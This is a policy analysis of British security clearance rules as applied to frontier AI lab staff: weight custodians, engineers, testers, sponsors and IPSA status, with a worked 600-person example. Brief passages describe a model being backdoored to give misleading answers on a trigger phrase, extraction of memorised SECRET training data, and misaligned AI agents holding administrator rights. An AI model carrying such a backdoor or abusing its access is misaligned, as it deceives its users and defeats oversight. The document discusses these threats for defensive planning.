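If a lab trains a model on public web pages, licensed books and its own code, and does no classified work, the custodians of its weights have no ground for clearance under the present rules. The classification policy does not cover the weights, because nobody made them while working for the government or entrusted them to it.

Selling the model to the government would not necessarily change this. If civil servants used it through ordinary accounts for OFFICIAL work, the lab's custodians would still have no reason to see anything SECRET. If a department installed a copy on a SECRET network, anyone who maintained that copy might need SC. Those who looked after the same weights at the lab would not need it unless they could also access or change the department's copy.

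If a lab gave AISI a copy of its model weights for testing, it would be entrusting an asset to the government, so AISI might decide to protect that copy as SECRET and restrict it to cleared officials. The lab's employees would still have access to the original without any state vetting. A thief would try the less protected original, so vetting only the officials would achieve little.

This is a good argument for changing the policy, but it does not affect what the policy now permits. On a broad reading of the equal-damage clause, the custodians meet the criterion, but they still cannot get a clearance until a department takes responsibility for their posts.

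### The same model adapted on SECRET data

Now suppose a department hires the lab to adapt the model using SECRET intelligence reports. The lab would probably fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and models can memorise parts of their training data. Someone with the adapted weights might be able to extract passages from the reports by asking the model the right questions, or learn which subjects the department cared about.

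The adapted weights would probably be SECRET, since the lab would have created them from SECRET material in the course of government work. A custodian with regular, uncontrolled access to them would need SC under the ordinary criterion for SECRET assets, so there would be no need to rely on the equal-damage clause or estimate what a thief could do with the model. The department that placed the contract would be responsible for setting the requirement, so premise 3 would also hold.

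Other employees could qualify on different grounds. Someone who selected the training reports or tested the finished model might learn enough to have a "comprehensive picture" of a SECRET project, which is a ground for SC. If the reports came from an allied government, access to another country's classified material could be another. If they were TOP SECRET codeword reports, the relevant clearance would be DV.

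The original weights would not become SECRET just because the lab had made an adapted copy. Some methods of fine-tuning leave them untouched and store the changes in a separate, much smaller file. If the lab kept that file and the combined model on an approved system, it could limit clearance to the people who worked on that system, and most of its custodians would not need it.

An engineer with access only to the original model could still harm the SECRET project by tampering with the model before the department's work began, for instance by training it to give misleading answers when a certain phrase appeared. If the fault survived fine-tuning, it would end up in the department's system. The engineer would never see a SECRET document but could "indirectly" do the same degree of damage. The equal-damage clause applies here even on the narrow reading, because the department has a SECRET project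 to protect. The department would have to decide how far back in the model's development to extend vetting, and could reasonably prefer testing the model for tampering to vetting everyone who had worked on it.

### A discovery that could break encryption

A lab may also produce something dangerous other than a model. Suppose researchers in its London office use AI to find a flaw in a widely used encryption method. A hostile state that learned of the flaw might be able to read government messages or bank records without the lab's weights. If the method protected enough important systems, premise 2 would be easier to establish for such a flaw than for a stolen model.

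Labs have recently made discoveries of this general kind. On 2 December 2026 the NSA (America's code-breaking agency) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms, but said the finding was separate from research that Anthropic had just published on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able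 to exploit it, and called the threat "the domain of national security". *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment.

British officials gave practical advice about replacing vulnerable encryption, not about vetting the people who find its weaknesses. Whitehouse insisted that the existing timetable for moving to quantum-resistant methods, with a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, was not optional. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) urged organisations to keep pace with faster changes in cryptography.

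On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering a much more direct approach, which would require US government clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. The story, reproduced in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The NSA was also considering a right to see significant code-breaking findings first, and limits on commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request.

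Reuters could not establish whether these proposals would become formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Reuters noted that governments often require clearances for company employees on sensitive government work, but that the US had rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that the labs had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption, which would explain the agency's urgency.

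OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's right to make decisions about this research. But the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that, under the restrictions, foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) found the same concern about national security among large companies and independent experts. Soghoian's objection is strongest against a long ban on research. A short delay might still be useful if it gave organisations time to replace the vulnerable encryption before anyone else found the flaw.

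Under current British rules, an unplanned discovery by a private lab is not a ground for clearance. The London researchers would not have been working for the government, and no department would be responsible for their posts. If the lab told the NCSC about the flaw, officials might classify their own assessment of it and limit it to people with DV. Researchers with no clearance could then know more about the flaw than many of those officials.

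Vetting the researchers at that point would come too late to control what they knew. Unlike a custodian's access to the weights, a mathematician's knowledge of a proof cannot be taken away if they fail vetting. One of Reuters' sources raised a similar problem, that the US government might classify non-American cryptographers' work and bar them from seeing it.

The NCSC could avoid this by commissioning the research in advance. Under the existing rules, it could classify the project, become responsible for the posts and have the researchers cleared before they started. That would not help with discoveries a lab made by accident or in research it chose to do alone. To cover those, the government would need a new policy that attached clearance to a type of research, as the NSA proposal would.

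An American rule could affect the London offices of US labs even if Britain did nothing. The proposal, as Reuters describes it, is for US government clearances, so a British SC or DV clearance would not be enough unless the two governments agreed to recognise it. Without such an agreement or an exemption, a lab might have to move the work to cleared colleagues in America, even if its British researchers had begun it.

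## Which AI company jobs would need which clearance level

The government's guidance on clearance levels does not mention jobs at AI companies, so a department or lab has to work out the level for each job from the general criteria. The level depends on what someone can access, how often, and whether anyone supervises them. Job titles are a poor guide to this, because one "infrastructure engineer" may be able to copy a frontier model while another can only restart failed servers.

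A lab's model weights are not normally classified, so few of its jobs need clearance today. Many more would need it if the government adopted a policy of protecting the strongest models' weights in the same way as SECRET or TOP SECRET assets.

### Weight custodians

A lab may move its weights only a few times a month, for example to a new data centre, but a custodian's permission to move them usually lasts as long as they hold the job. A custodian who does no classified work needs no clearance today.

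If the government protected weights as SECRET, the obvious level would be SC. A more cautious department might prefer eSC. *National security vetting* lists access to certain information systems as a ground for eSC, and the system that stores a lab's weights could be one of these. eSC also includes an interview and a financial review, which seem sensible for someone whom a foreign state might try to bribe.

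Custodians of weights protected as TOP SECRET would need DV unless the lab limited what each could do alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, requires two people to authorise any operation on the weights. At least one must be a custodian vetted to the highest of the draft's five levels. A lab can enforce the two-person rule by giving each person only part of a cryptographic key.

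SC allows occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET assets, so a custodian with SC could arguably carry out rare transfers while a custodian with DV supervises. A department might still require DV for both, since two colleagues who approve each other's requests every week may stop checking them closely.

### Infrastructure engineers with administrator rights

The engineers who run the clusters that train models and serve them to customers may outnumber the custodians several times over. Some can reach the weights even though they are not authorised to copy them. An administrator may be able to grant themselves a custodian's permissions, copy a disk or read a machine's memory while the model is running. Administrators use their system privileges every day, mostly unsupervised, and sometimes at night when a fault interrupts training.

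Like custodians, engineers whose rights extend to the machines holding the weights need no clearance today. These engineers would need SC or eSC if the weights counted as SECRET, and DV if the weights counted as TOP SECRET. Engineers without rights on those machines would need none of these clearances.

It can be hard to tell which engineers need clearance. OpenAI's *Network Engineer* in London works on connections between offices, labs, cloud systems and production services. Someone in such a job might be unable to open a file of model weights but able to create a network route that a colleague could use to send it out. A department would have to examine the controls on network changes before deciding whether the post needed clearance.

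The government already requires SC for some similar work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* until July 2026 and made appointment conditional on SC. The engineer helps secure the cloud platform on which AISI tests frontier models, including its systems for identity, passwords and encryption keys. An engineer at a lab could do nearly the same work for the same models without clearance.

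This doesn't show that AISI considers weights equivalent to SECRET assets, because AISI is part of a government department and its engineers may see official secrets unrelated to weights. AISI tells applicants on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that vetting requirements vary by role and that some roles need none. But AISI chose SC specifically for this post, since the standard text in the same advert mentions only the BPSS and a strong preference for people eligible for CTC.

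Some administrator accounts may belong to AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct form of insider threat, though their draft has no measures specific to it. A department could vet the engineers who give such an agent its permissions, but it would need technical tests to assess the agent itself.

### Security staff who read classified threat reports

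Most of a lab's security staff can do their jobs without access to government secrets. For example, OpenAI's UK-based *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* carries out long investigations of skilled hackers who target the company or misuse its models, using data from internal monitoring, open sources and vendors. OpenAI lists no clearance among the job's requirements.

Classified reports might still help a lab notice an attack that it would miss using only its own data. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by foreign states. Gekker and colleagues point out that labs face state attackers but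 have limited access to classified intelligence about them.

The clearance level would depend on how the reports were classified and how often someone read them. The BPSS would be enough for a single supervised SECRET briefing. Someone who read SECRET reports every month would need SC, or eSC if the reports carried a codeword. Someone who regularly read TOP SECRET reports would need DV. If the lab had no approved site, its staff would probably have to read the reports in a government building.

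Cleared readers cannot freely share what they learn with uncleared colleagues. Suppose a SECRET report identifies a server that hackers are using to attack AI companies. The reader will want a network engineer to block it immediately, but the engineer has no clearance. The department could release the server's address at OFFICIAL and keep the rest of the report SECRET, or it could have the engineer cleared too. The lab would need fewer cleared readers if the department were willing to release more at OFFICIAL.

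Protecting weights as SECRET or TOP SECRET would not change the clearance needed to read threat reports. If someone who read the reports also controlled access to the weights, their post would need the higher of the two clearances.

### Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities

Labs test whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into a computer network. A researcher who does this with published science and a simulated network needs no clearance. If a department supplies classified material, such as an assessment of which steps in making a weapon are hardest for terrorists, regular work with it would require SC if it was SECRET and DV if it was TOP SECRET.

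Public research bodies in Britain do ask for DV in neighbouring fields. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, required eligibility for DV from a researcher in offensive security (how to break into systems) and from a data scientist working on national security in Cheltenham, where it also offered extra pay to anyone who held DV. The Institute can require this because these researchers work on projects for national security bodies, a reason that would not apply to a lab testing its own models at its own expense.

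A lab that works with the government may not need clearances for all its testers. In the United States, OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* role is for someone with a TS/SCI clearance, which covers top secret material and specially restricted intelligence. The lead arranges evaluations with government partners, while technical staff elsewhere in the company often design, run and interpret them. A London lab could do something similar when a cleared employee can turn a classified concern into an unclassified test, but not if the test data themselves were SECRET.

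Clearance also matters less when the confidential information belongs to the lab. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It does not mention clearance for company staff, who would not have needed it to share their own employers' information.

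There is an argument for vetting testers more thoroughly whatever material they start with, because a test can itself produce dangerous information. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which deals with American export controls, proposes three grades of checks:

- For most employees, a lab would check their immigration status and whether their names appeared on government lists.
- Employees who use unreleased models, or run chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber evaluations, would have a deeper review of their contacts with certain countries.
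- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most rigorous scrutiny.

A dangerous answer from a private test isn't government information, so seeing one does not call for clearance under British rules. If model weights became protected assets, a tester who could use the model but not copy it would still have a much weaker case for clearance than a custodian of the weights. The lab could record the tester's questions and cut off access at any time, but it would have neither control over someone who had left with a copy.

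An employee who can switch off the safeguards on a public model is a harder case. They could give outsiders many of the benefits of stealing the model without transferring any files, at least until colleagues noticed. A department that relied on the equal-damage clause would have to consider this post as well as the custodians' posts.

### Engineers who work on government systems

Under the ordinary rules, an engineer who maintains a model on a SECRET network needs SC, and one who maintains a model on a TOP SECRET network needs DV. The access is usually continuous and hard to supervise, because the engineer may understand the system better than anyone else on site. The level depends on the classification of the government's information, so a change in the status of the lab's own weights would not affect it.

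The labs already recruit for this work:

- Anthropic's *Applied AI Architect, Public Sector*, in London, includes work with the Ministry of Defence and intelligence agencies. Anthropic looks for active SC, and willingness to go through DV if a customer requires it.
- Anthropic's *Applied AI, UK Public Sector* requires active clearance without specifying a level.
- Anthropic's *Applied AI, Product Engineer, UK Public Sector* is open to people with active DV or with experience of civil government. Someone with only the second could presumably start on unclassified work.
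- OpenAI's *Strategic Delivery Lead, International Public Sector* is for someone who leads large government projects. UK candidates should hold SC, DV or something comparable, or be eligible for it.

Anthropic's preference for people who are already cleared does not fit well with the Cabinet Office's policy on existing clearances, but is understandable because a customer may not want to wait for vetting. Either the lab or its government customer would have to take over sponsorship of a new recruit's clearance, and the adverts do not specify which.

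Policy staff who deal with the security services may also need clearance. Anthropic's *National Security Lead, Europe*, based in London, is for someone willing and able to go through DV. Google DeepMind's *UK and Europe National Security Lead, DeepMind* (2026) has very similar duties. The holder is the company's main contact with defence and intelligence bodies in Britain, NATO and the Five Eyes, but the advert lists no clearance. Google DeepMind may expect discussions with these bodies to stay at OFFICIAL, or it may assume that anyone with the required seven years' experience in national security, defence or intelligence will have little trouble getting clearance later.

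These adverts show what labs look for in recruits, which may be more than the rules require. They are all for jobs dealing with government customers or officials, so they don't show whether labs would want clearance for the custodians and administrators who protect the models.

### Directors and security controllers

A company whose site has FSC needs a security controller to keep track of who has clearance, what they may see and what they must report. A director must answer for these arrangements at board level. Even if they never work on a model, both would normally need SC at a site approved for SECRET, and DV if they had frequent and uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material. Nationality rules also limit who can hold these positions.

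In the United States, OpenAI has a team that handles employees' security clearances. Its *Personnel Security Specialist* manages clearance requests, maintains records in government systems and helps employees get the approvals they need for classified programmes. A British lab with a dozen cleared employees might need only one security controller and a deputy.

The controller and the directors don't need clearance unless the lab has an approved site or does other classified work. A policy that protected weights as SECRET would presumably require labs to have approved sites, so these people would then need clearance. The chief executive might also need clearance as a custodian, if he or she could order a release that no engineer would dare to make alone. A lab could avoid this by requiring two other people to approve the order before it took effect.

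### Data-centre, guarding and cleaning staff

A data-centre technician may spend several hours alone replacing disks and processors in the machines that hold a frontier model, and a cleaner may be in the same room every evening. Neither would usually have a password, but a spy could pay either of them to remove a disk or attach a device. Labs often depend on other companies for this work. For example, OpenAI's *Corporate Security Operations Manager, London* directly manages local security contractors and guards.

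Today these workers need no clearance at most private sites, but they need CTC at any site that officials consider a likely terrorist target. If weights counted as SECRET, a technician who worked unescorted on machines holding readable weights should have SC. Encryption could make a stolen disk useless, which would make it much less important to vet the people who replace disks.

Escorting people is an alternative to vetting them, but it takes up cleared staff's time. Thiergart and colleagues allow only people vetted to their highest level to enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and require two such people to be there at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers, must have a continuous escort. An hour's cleaning each day would therefore occupy two vetted people for a combined 730 hours a year, nearly half of one person's annual working hours. A lab might find it easier to have a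 regular cleaner vetted.

### The levels compared

The table is an analysis based on the published criteria, not official policy. "None" means no national security clearance, although people working on government contracts would still need the BPSS. The last two columns assume a new policy and a department responsible for the posts.

| Job | What the person can reach | How continuous and supervised | Level today | If weights counted as SECRET | If weights counted as TOP SECRET |
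|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight custodian | Complete copies of the model | Lasting permission; a second person may have to approve each transfer | None | SC, or eSC by agreement | DV; arguably SC for rare transfers under a DV holder's supervision |
| Infrastructure engineer with administrator rights over weights | Disks, memory and permissions on machines that hold the model | Daily and mostly unsupervised | None | SC, or eSC by agreement | DV |
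| Reader of classified threat reports | Government intelligence about attackers | From one supervised briefing to regular reading | BPSS for an exceptional supervised SECRET briefing; SC for regular SECRET; DV for regular TOP SECRET | No change | No change |
| Tester of dangerous capabilities | The model's answers; sometimes classified test material | Regular; the lab can record use of the model | None with public material; SC or DV with classified material | No change unless the tester can copy weights or disable public safeguards | No change, with the same exceptions |
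| Engineer on a government system | A department's network and data | Usually continuous and hard to supervise | SC for SECRET; DV for TOP SECRET | No change | No change |
| Director or security controller | Security records and decisions for an approved site | Continuous | None without classified work; normally SC with an approved site | SC | SC, or DV with frequent, uncontrolled access |
| Data-centre technician | Machines that hold the model | Regular and sometimes alone | None; CTC at some sites | SC if unescorted and able to reach readable weights | DV on the same conditions |
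| Cleaner or guard | Rooms around the machines, and sometimes the machines | Regular; an escort is possible | None; CTC at some sites | None with an escort; SC if alone with readable weights | None with an escort; DV if alone with readable weights |

### How weight-security frameworks grade staff

Specialists in AI security have also tried to match checks to the harm an employee could do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, set out the five security levels now common in the field, which match stronger defences to more capable attackers. In a newsletter about the findings, RAND advised labs to start immediately by reducing the number of people authorised to access weights and setting up insider-threat programmes. This advice is a useful test of any plan for government clearance, because someone with no access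 to the weights doesn't need vetting to protect them.

Later frameworks cover individual jobs in more detail. In November 2025, the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from several labs, produced a scheme of five sensitivity levels for staff. Thiergart and colleagues included it in their draft standard in March 2026. A lab would assign every position a level, from the lowest for ordinary office jobs to the highest for weight custodians.

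Everyone would complete a form modelled on the US government's clearance questionnaire, and the lab would check the answers against sources it could lawfully use. People at the two highest levels and their referees would also have interviews. Employees at the third level would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth would also give notice of travel, and custodians would accept restrictions that continued after they left.

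The checks on custodians include interviews, which makes them look more like DV than SC. Under the draft, a lab would rescreen custodians every 13 months and staff at the lowest level every 18 months, whereas SC can last ten years before formal review. Aftercare continues between British reviews, so the difference in actual oversight may be smaller than the difference in review intervals.

Thiergart and colleagues are not confident that companies can do enough alone. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether labs will need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. They also do not resolve how to screen people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad. Most of a London lab's staff would fall into one or both groups, so the lab could not simply copy the American procedures.

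A US presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. According to Just Security, these partnerships could include help with personnel vetting. The main measures Britain announced in October included no comparable offer.

Vetting only custodians would also leave a lab's research methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies five levels of security to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. The third level adds formal classification, separate compartments for different areas of knowledge and controls on insider risk. Protection against the most capable states could require intensive vetting. According to the full report, this knowledge is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents,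 conversations and people's expertise. To protect it as well, Britain might have to vet most of a lab's researchers.

Vetting is not obviously the first priority. Nevo's later proposal for an American security programme, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, includes personnel security as one of five areas of work. But enhanced background checks were not among the top ten priorities in the exercise run by Gekker and colleagues. Hardware that protects weights while a model is running came fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for storing them came eighth. Several of those who ran the exercise work for a company that sells security assessments to labs, but this gives them no clear reason to favour hardware over vetting.

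Technical protection will take time. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab could reach the third security level in about a year and the fourth in two to three, but that the fifth would take at least five years and need government support. The Security Level 5 Task Force aims to make the fifth level achievable sooner, by 2028 or 2029. On either timetable, more people will have access to labs' weights for several years than will eventually need it. A government that introduced clearance now would therefore have to vet people whose access the lab might later remove.

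### A London lab of 600 people

Suppose a lab employs 600 people in London. Ten are weight custodians, and 60 are infrastructure engineers whose administrator rights give them access to the weights. Another six employees regularly read SECRET threat reports, and eight engineers work on a SECRET government system. The groups do not overlap. All the classified work takes place on government premises, so the lab has no approved site of its own.

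Today only the six readers and the eight engineers on the government system need clearance, and all 14 need SC. If the government protected the lab's weights as SECRET, the custodians and infrastructure engineers would need SC too, which would raise the total to 84, or 14 per cent of the staff. The custodians, who are the most obvious people to vet, would account for only ten of the 70 additional clearances.

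The lab could reduce the total by putting the weights on a separate group of machines and giving most infrastructure engineers rights only over the rest of the cluster. To decide how many engineers still needed access to the weights, it might start with round-the-clock cover. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes 17,520 working hours a year. An engineer who works 37.5 hours a week for 44 weeks provides 1,650, so the lab would need 11 engineers, or 12 to allow for sickness.

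| Group | People | Clearances today | If weights counted | After narrowing administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight custodians | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Infrastructure engineers | 60 | 0 | 60 | 12 |
| Readers of SECRET threat reports | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Engineers on a SECRET government system | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Everyone else | 516 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 14 | 84 | 36 |

Narrowing the rights would reduce the total from 84 to 36, and 48 engineers would keep their jobs without going through vetting. This reduction would matter more if the weights counted as TOP SECRET, because the lab would then need 22 people with DV, instead of 70, to protect them. In either case, a new approved site would add a security controller and at least one director to the total.

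The separation would have to work in practice. An engineer with no formal right to the weights might find a flaw that gave them access, perhaps with the help of the lab's own model. Given the recent results on AISI's cyber ranges, a department would be unwise to rely on a list of permissions. It should ask skilled testers to start with an ordinary engineer's account and try to reach the weights. If they succeeded, the other 48 engineers could still do the damage that clearance was meant to prevent.

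Thiergart and colleagues also suggest physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit was 100 kilobytes a second, copying them over the network would take about 116 days, which would give the lab a good chance of noticing. The right limit is still an open question, and a limit would not stop someone who could walk out with a disk.

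The example also assumes that the lab's researchers cannot copy the weights. At many labs, some researchers might need to open the files to train a model further or study how it works internally. If 120 of the other 516 employees could do this, the total would be 204, and restricting the infrastructure engineers would only reduce it to 156.

The lab could stop these researchers from handling the files directly. Under the draft standard, they would submit code for testing and approval before it ran on the protected machines, and could not type commands there and see the results immediately. Fewer people would need clearance, but researchers who now try dozens of small changes in an afternoon would have to wait for approval. A lab racing its competitors might therefore prefer to have all 120 researchers vetted.

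## Who can sponsor AI company staff under present rules

A frontier lab's most likely sponsor today is a government body that gives it classified work. Once a lab has such work, a defence supplier or a trade association may be able to sponsor some of its staff instead. A lab with enough cleared people can also apply for Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), the status that lets a company sponsor its own staff. All of these sponsors need evidence that the employee will handle classified material or enter a protected site, so they cannot sponsor an employee responsible for model weights merely because the weights are dangerous.

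The labs also work with the government without a contract, mainly by letting AISI test their models. The table is an analysis of the published rules, and its last column shows whether this testing would give each sponsor enough reason to put lab staff forward for clearance.

| Possible sponsor | Link it would need | Public evidence that it sponsors outsiders | Is voluntary testing enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
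| Department or agency buying from the lab | Classified contract, or talks about one | Strong: the usual route for contractors | No |
| Ministry of Defence (MOD) | Classified defence contract, or talks about one | Strong: detailed published procedures | No |
| Cleared defence supplier | Subcontract or joint work on a defence programme, with MOD approval | Strong, but normally for two people at first | No |
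| The lab itself, through IPSA | Defence contract or subcontract, and 20 cleared people | Strong for defence contractors; none published for frontier labs | No |
| ADS, a trade association | Membership, and evidence that the post needs clearance | Strong: ADS offers this as a service | No |
| AISI, through the Cabinet Office | Classified work with the lab, or classified findings its staff must see | None published for lab staff | Only if staff must see classified findings |
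| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Classified work, regular classified briefings or a secondment | Some: it takes secondees from industry | No |

### Departments that give a lab classified work

The UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021) gives sponsorship by the contracting authority as the main route for contractors that cannot sponsor their own staff. Any department can be a contracting authority. The UK government's *Industrial Security* (2018), an older set of rules for all departments, makes each department oversee the security of its own classified contracts. Departments could once ask the MOD to do this for them, but the government removed that option in 2010. A lab that wins SECRET work from the Home Office should therefore expect the Home Office to arrange its staff's clearances.

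Clearances that a department sponsors for pre-contract talks have limited use. If the lab has no approved site, officials may disclose SECRET material to its representatives only on the department's own premises. They may also end the talks without explanation, as the Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) states for defence contracts. The department would then have no contract with the lab and no reason to maintain the clearances.

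Once the MOD awards a contract, its project team consults the company's security controller, confirms which employees need clearance and at what level, and agrees who will run the vetting process. A small supplier may never need its own sponsor account.

The 600-person lab in the earlier example could have two sponsors. The department that owns the SECRET system could sponsor the eight engineers who maintain it, and whichever body supplies the threat reports could sponsor the six people who read them.

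Sponsorship is less certain for the six readers, because the published rules for contractors cover contracts and talks that might lead to one, and a company may receive threat reports without either. Regular access to SECRET material is still an ordinary ground for SC, so the body that owns the reports could reasonably sponsor the readers, but it would take on aftercare for people it neither employs nor pays.

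### The Ministry of Defence and its suppliers

The MOD has the most developed arrangements for clearing outsiders. Its Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) assesses companies for both IPSA and Facility Security Clearance (FSC). ISAC helps companies obtain either status "when contractually required", according to the MOD guidance page *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, last updated in April 2026. ISAC can also sponsor clearances for a company's security controller and deputy, so a new supplier can get the cleared controller it needs before it can put anyone else forward.

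Some defence contracts don't lead to clearances. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which leads research for the MOD, screens its suppliers' research workers using its own form, which incorporates the BPSS. An AI lab could probably do unclassified research for Dstl with this screening alone. If the work requires an approved site, Dstl starts to sponsor the supplier's FSC once the supplier has won the contract or is about to win it.

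A company that already holds FSC can bring a lab into a defence programme. The current procedure is in the Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026). Suppose that a defence company wants to build a lab's model into a SECRET planning system, and that the lab has no FSC:

1. The company consults the MOD team in charge of the programme.

2. It holds first talks with the lab, without discussing anything SECRET or making any commitment.

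3. It arranges vetting or BPSS checks for the lab employees with whom it will discuss the work, normally two people.

4. Once satisfied that the lab can do the job, it asks the MOD team for approval. The application form covers the lab's directors, its parent company and anyone who owns more than a fifth of its shares.

5. If the team approves, ISAC assesses the lab's site for FSC, and the company may request clearances for more of the lab's staff.

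6. The company may send SECRET material to the lab only after the site has full FSC. Provisional FSC, which some companies receive while bidding, is not enough.

If the two employees fail vetting, the company must tell the MOD immediately, and the MOD may reconsider whether the company is suitable.

The procedure also covers joint ventures and other collaboration in which the lab has no subcontract. A lab could therefore get a few people cleared without signing a contract with anyone, if the work supports a particular MOD programme. Voluntary testing by AISI does not meet this condition because it does not support a defence programme.

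An American lab would face a further restriction if its London team needed help from headquarters. A supplier may release SECRET material to an overseas site only if the MOD approves and the site already has a facility clearance. Both conditions would have to be met before the London team could send a SECRET fault report to the people in San Francisco who trained the model.

A defence company with IPSA can sponsor people it does not employ, including staff of its subcontractors and partner companies. It remains responsible for them until their clearance lapses or another sponsor takes over. Some companies may not want that responsibility for an AI lab's engineers, particularly if the lab sells similar services to the same customers.

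### Self-sponsorship through IPSA

A lab with IPSA status could open vetting applications itself. The government describes the status as "a privilege and not a right". To apply, a company must:

- have a legitimate need to provide vetted workers for classified contracts, or be applying for FSC;
- appear on the Companies House register and run its vetting operations from the UK;
- have at least 20 cleared people, or forecast that it will have them within three years of meeting the IPSA standards;
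- already have a contract with the MOD, a foreign equivalent or an international defence organisation such as NATO, or be a subcontractor in the supply chain of the MOD or a foreign equivalent;
- have at least one director who is a British national living in the UK, holds SC or above and takes responsibility for personnel security;
- have a personnel security controller who is a British national and holds SC or above.

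Dual nationals can fill both roles if one of their nationalities is British. The controller can apply for SC as part of the process, with the contracting authority or ISAC as sponsor. Some contracting authorities may also require most of the directors to be British.

ISAC first checks the company and its entire board, then asks for evidence that the company can look after cleared staff. The company must keep a register that includes the justification for each clearance, assess the insider risk of different roles, and have procedures for overseas travel, suspicious behaviour and discipline. ISAC does not publish its scoring criteria. After granting the status, it reviews the company every year, with a fuller assessment every three years.

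A company has no right of appeal if ISAC refuses or later withdraws its status. It must then ask its contracting authority to sponsor any further clearances. The accreditors must follow public law principles, so a company might still be able to ask a court to review whether they acted lawfully. That would be slow, and a company that wanted more government work might be reluctant to try it.

The published IPSA policy is still version 1.0, from May 2021. According to govdiff's *Industry security notices* (2025), the MOD withdrew its notice about IPSA on 22 October 2024, describing it as "superseded by existing policy". The MOD's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), a running list last updated on 2 December 2026, contains no replacement. The scheme continues, since ISAC was still offering help with it in April 2026. The MOD may have thought the notice unnecessary once the full policy was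 available. But ISAC shares documents with approved companies on a restricted website, so it may use newer terms that the public cannot see.

### Whether the 600-person lab would qualify

The lab in the example has 14 people with SC, six fewer than the minimum. Its director and security controller would also need SC. If ISAC counted them, the total would be 16, and the lab would still need a credible forecast of at least four more cleared people within three years. A second SECRET project the same size as the first would be enough. ISAC looks more closely at companies that repeatedly overestimate, so the lab could not rely indefinitely on contracts it hoped to win.

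The lab would meet the contract condition if the eight engineers worked on an MOD system, or if the lab were a subcontractor to a defence company. It would fail if the engineers worked on a Home Office system, even if it had 100 cleared employees. A collaboration without a subcontract would probably not count either, although it could get two of the lab's staff cleared.

The focus on defence comes partly from how the scheme began. According to the UK government's *IPSA PRF Guide* (2021), the government introduced IPSA first for MOD contractors with FSC because they already had sponsor accounts and many cleared staff. By November 2024, ISAC aimed to run pilots in smaller departments and then expand across government within three years, according to the Government Security Group's *Industry Security Assurance Centre*. In April 2026, ISAC's public guidance still described its job as serving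 defence contractors. If ISAC does expand and changes the contract condition to match, labs that work only for civilian departments could apply.

If the lab did get IPSA status, its security controller would decide which employees to put forward, but could not include the ten weight custodians under the rules. The UK government's *IPSA Evidence Cover Sheet* requires everyone the lab sponsors to have a clear need for access to material classified SECRET or above. The main policy also covers people who need to enter sites that require vetting, but the custodians would not meet that condition either. The controller would have to write a justification for each custodian in the vetting register, and protecting the company's own model is not an accepted justification.

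The status would still let the lab start applications for new project staff without waiting for an official in each customer department, and take over clearances that recruits had held elsewhere. But the lab would need a trained controller, a secure register and enough staff to handle aftercare. For 14 people, leaving sponsorship to the customers might be cheaper.

### Trade associations

A lab with too few cleared people for IPSA could turn to the trade association ADS, which can sponsor clearances through central government or Warwickshire Police. ADS decides case by case, using a form on which the member company explains why it needs cleared employees.

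The member company can carry out the BPSS itself, following guidance from ADS, or pay for a screening service. ADS then opens the application, usually within five to seven days of receiving the completed paperwork. It normally arranges new SC clearances for five years and DV for three, well below the government's maximum periods. Cleared employees must complete an annual appraisal, even at SC, and report all foreign travel to ADS. The company must tell ADS immediately when someone leaves or no longer needs the clearance.

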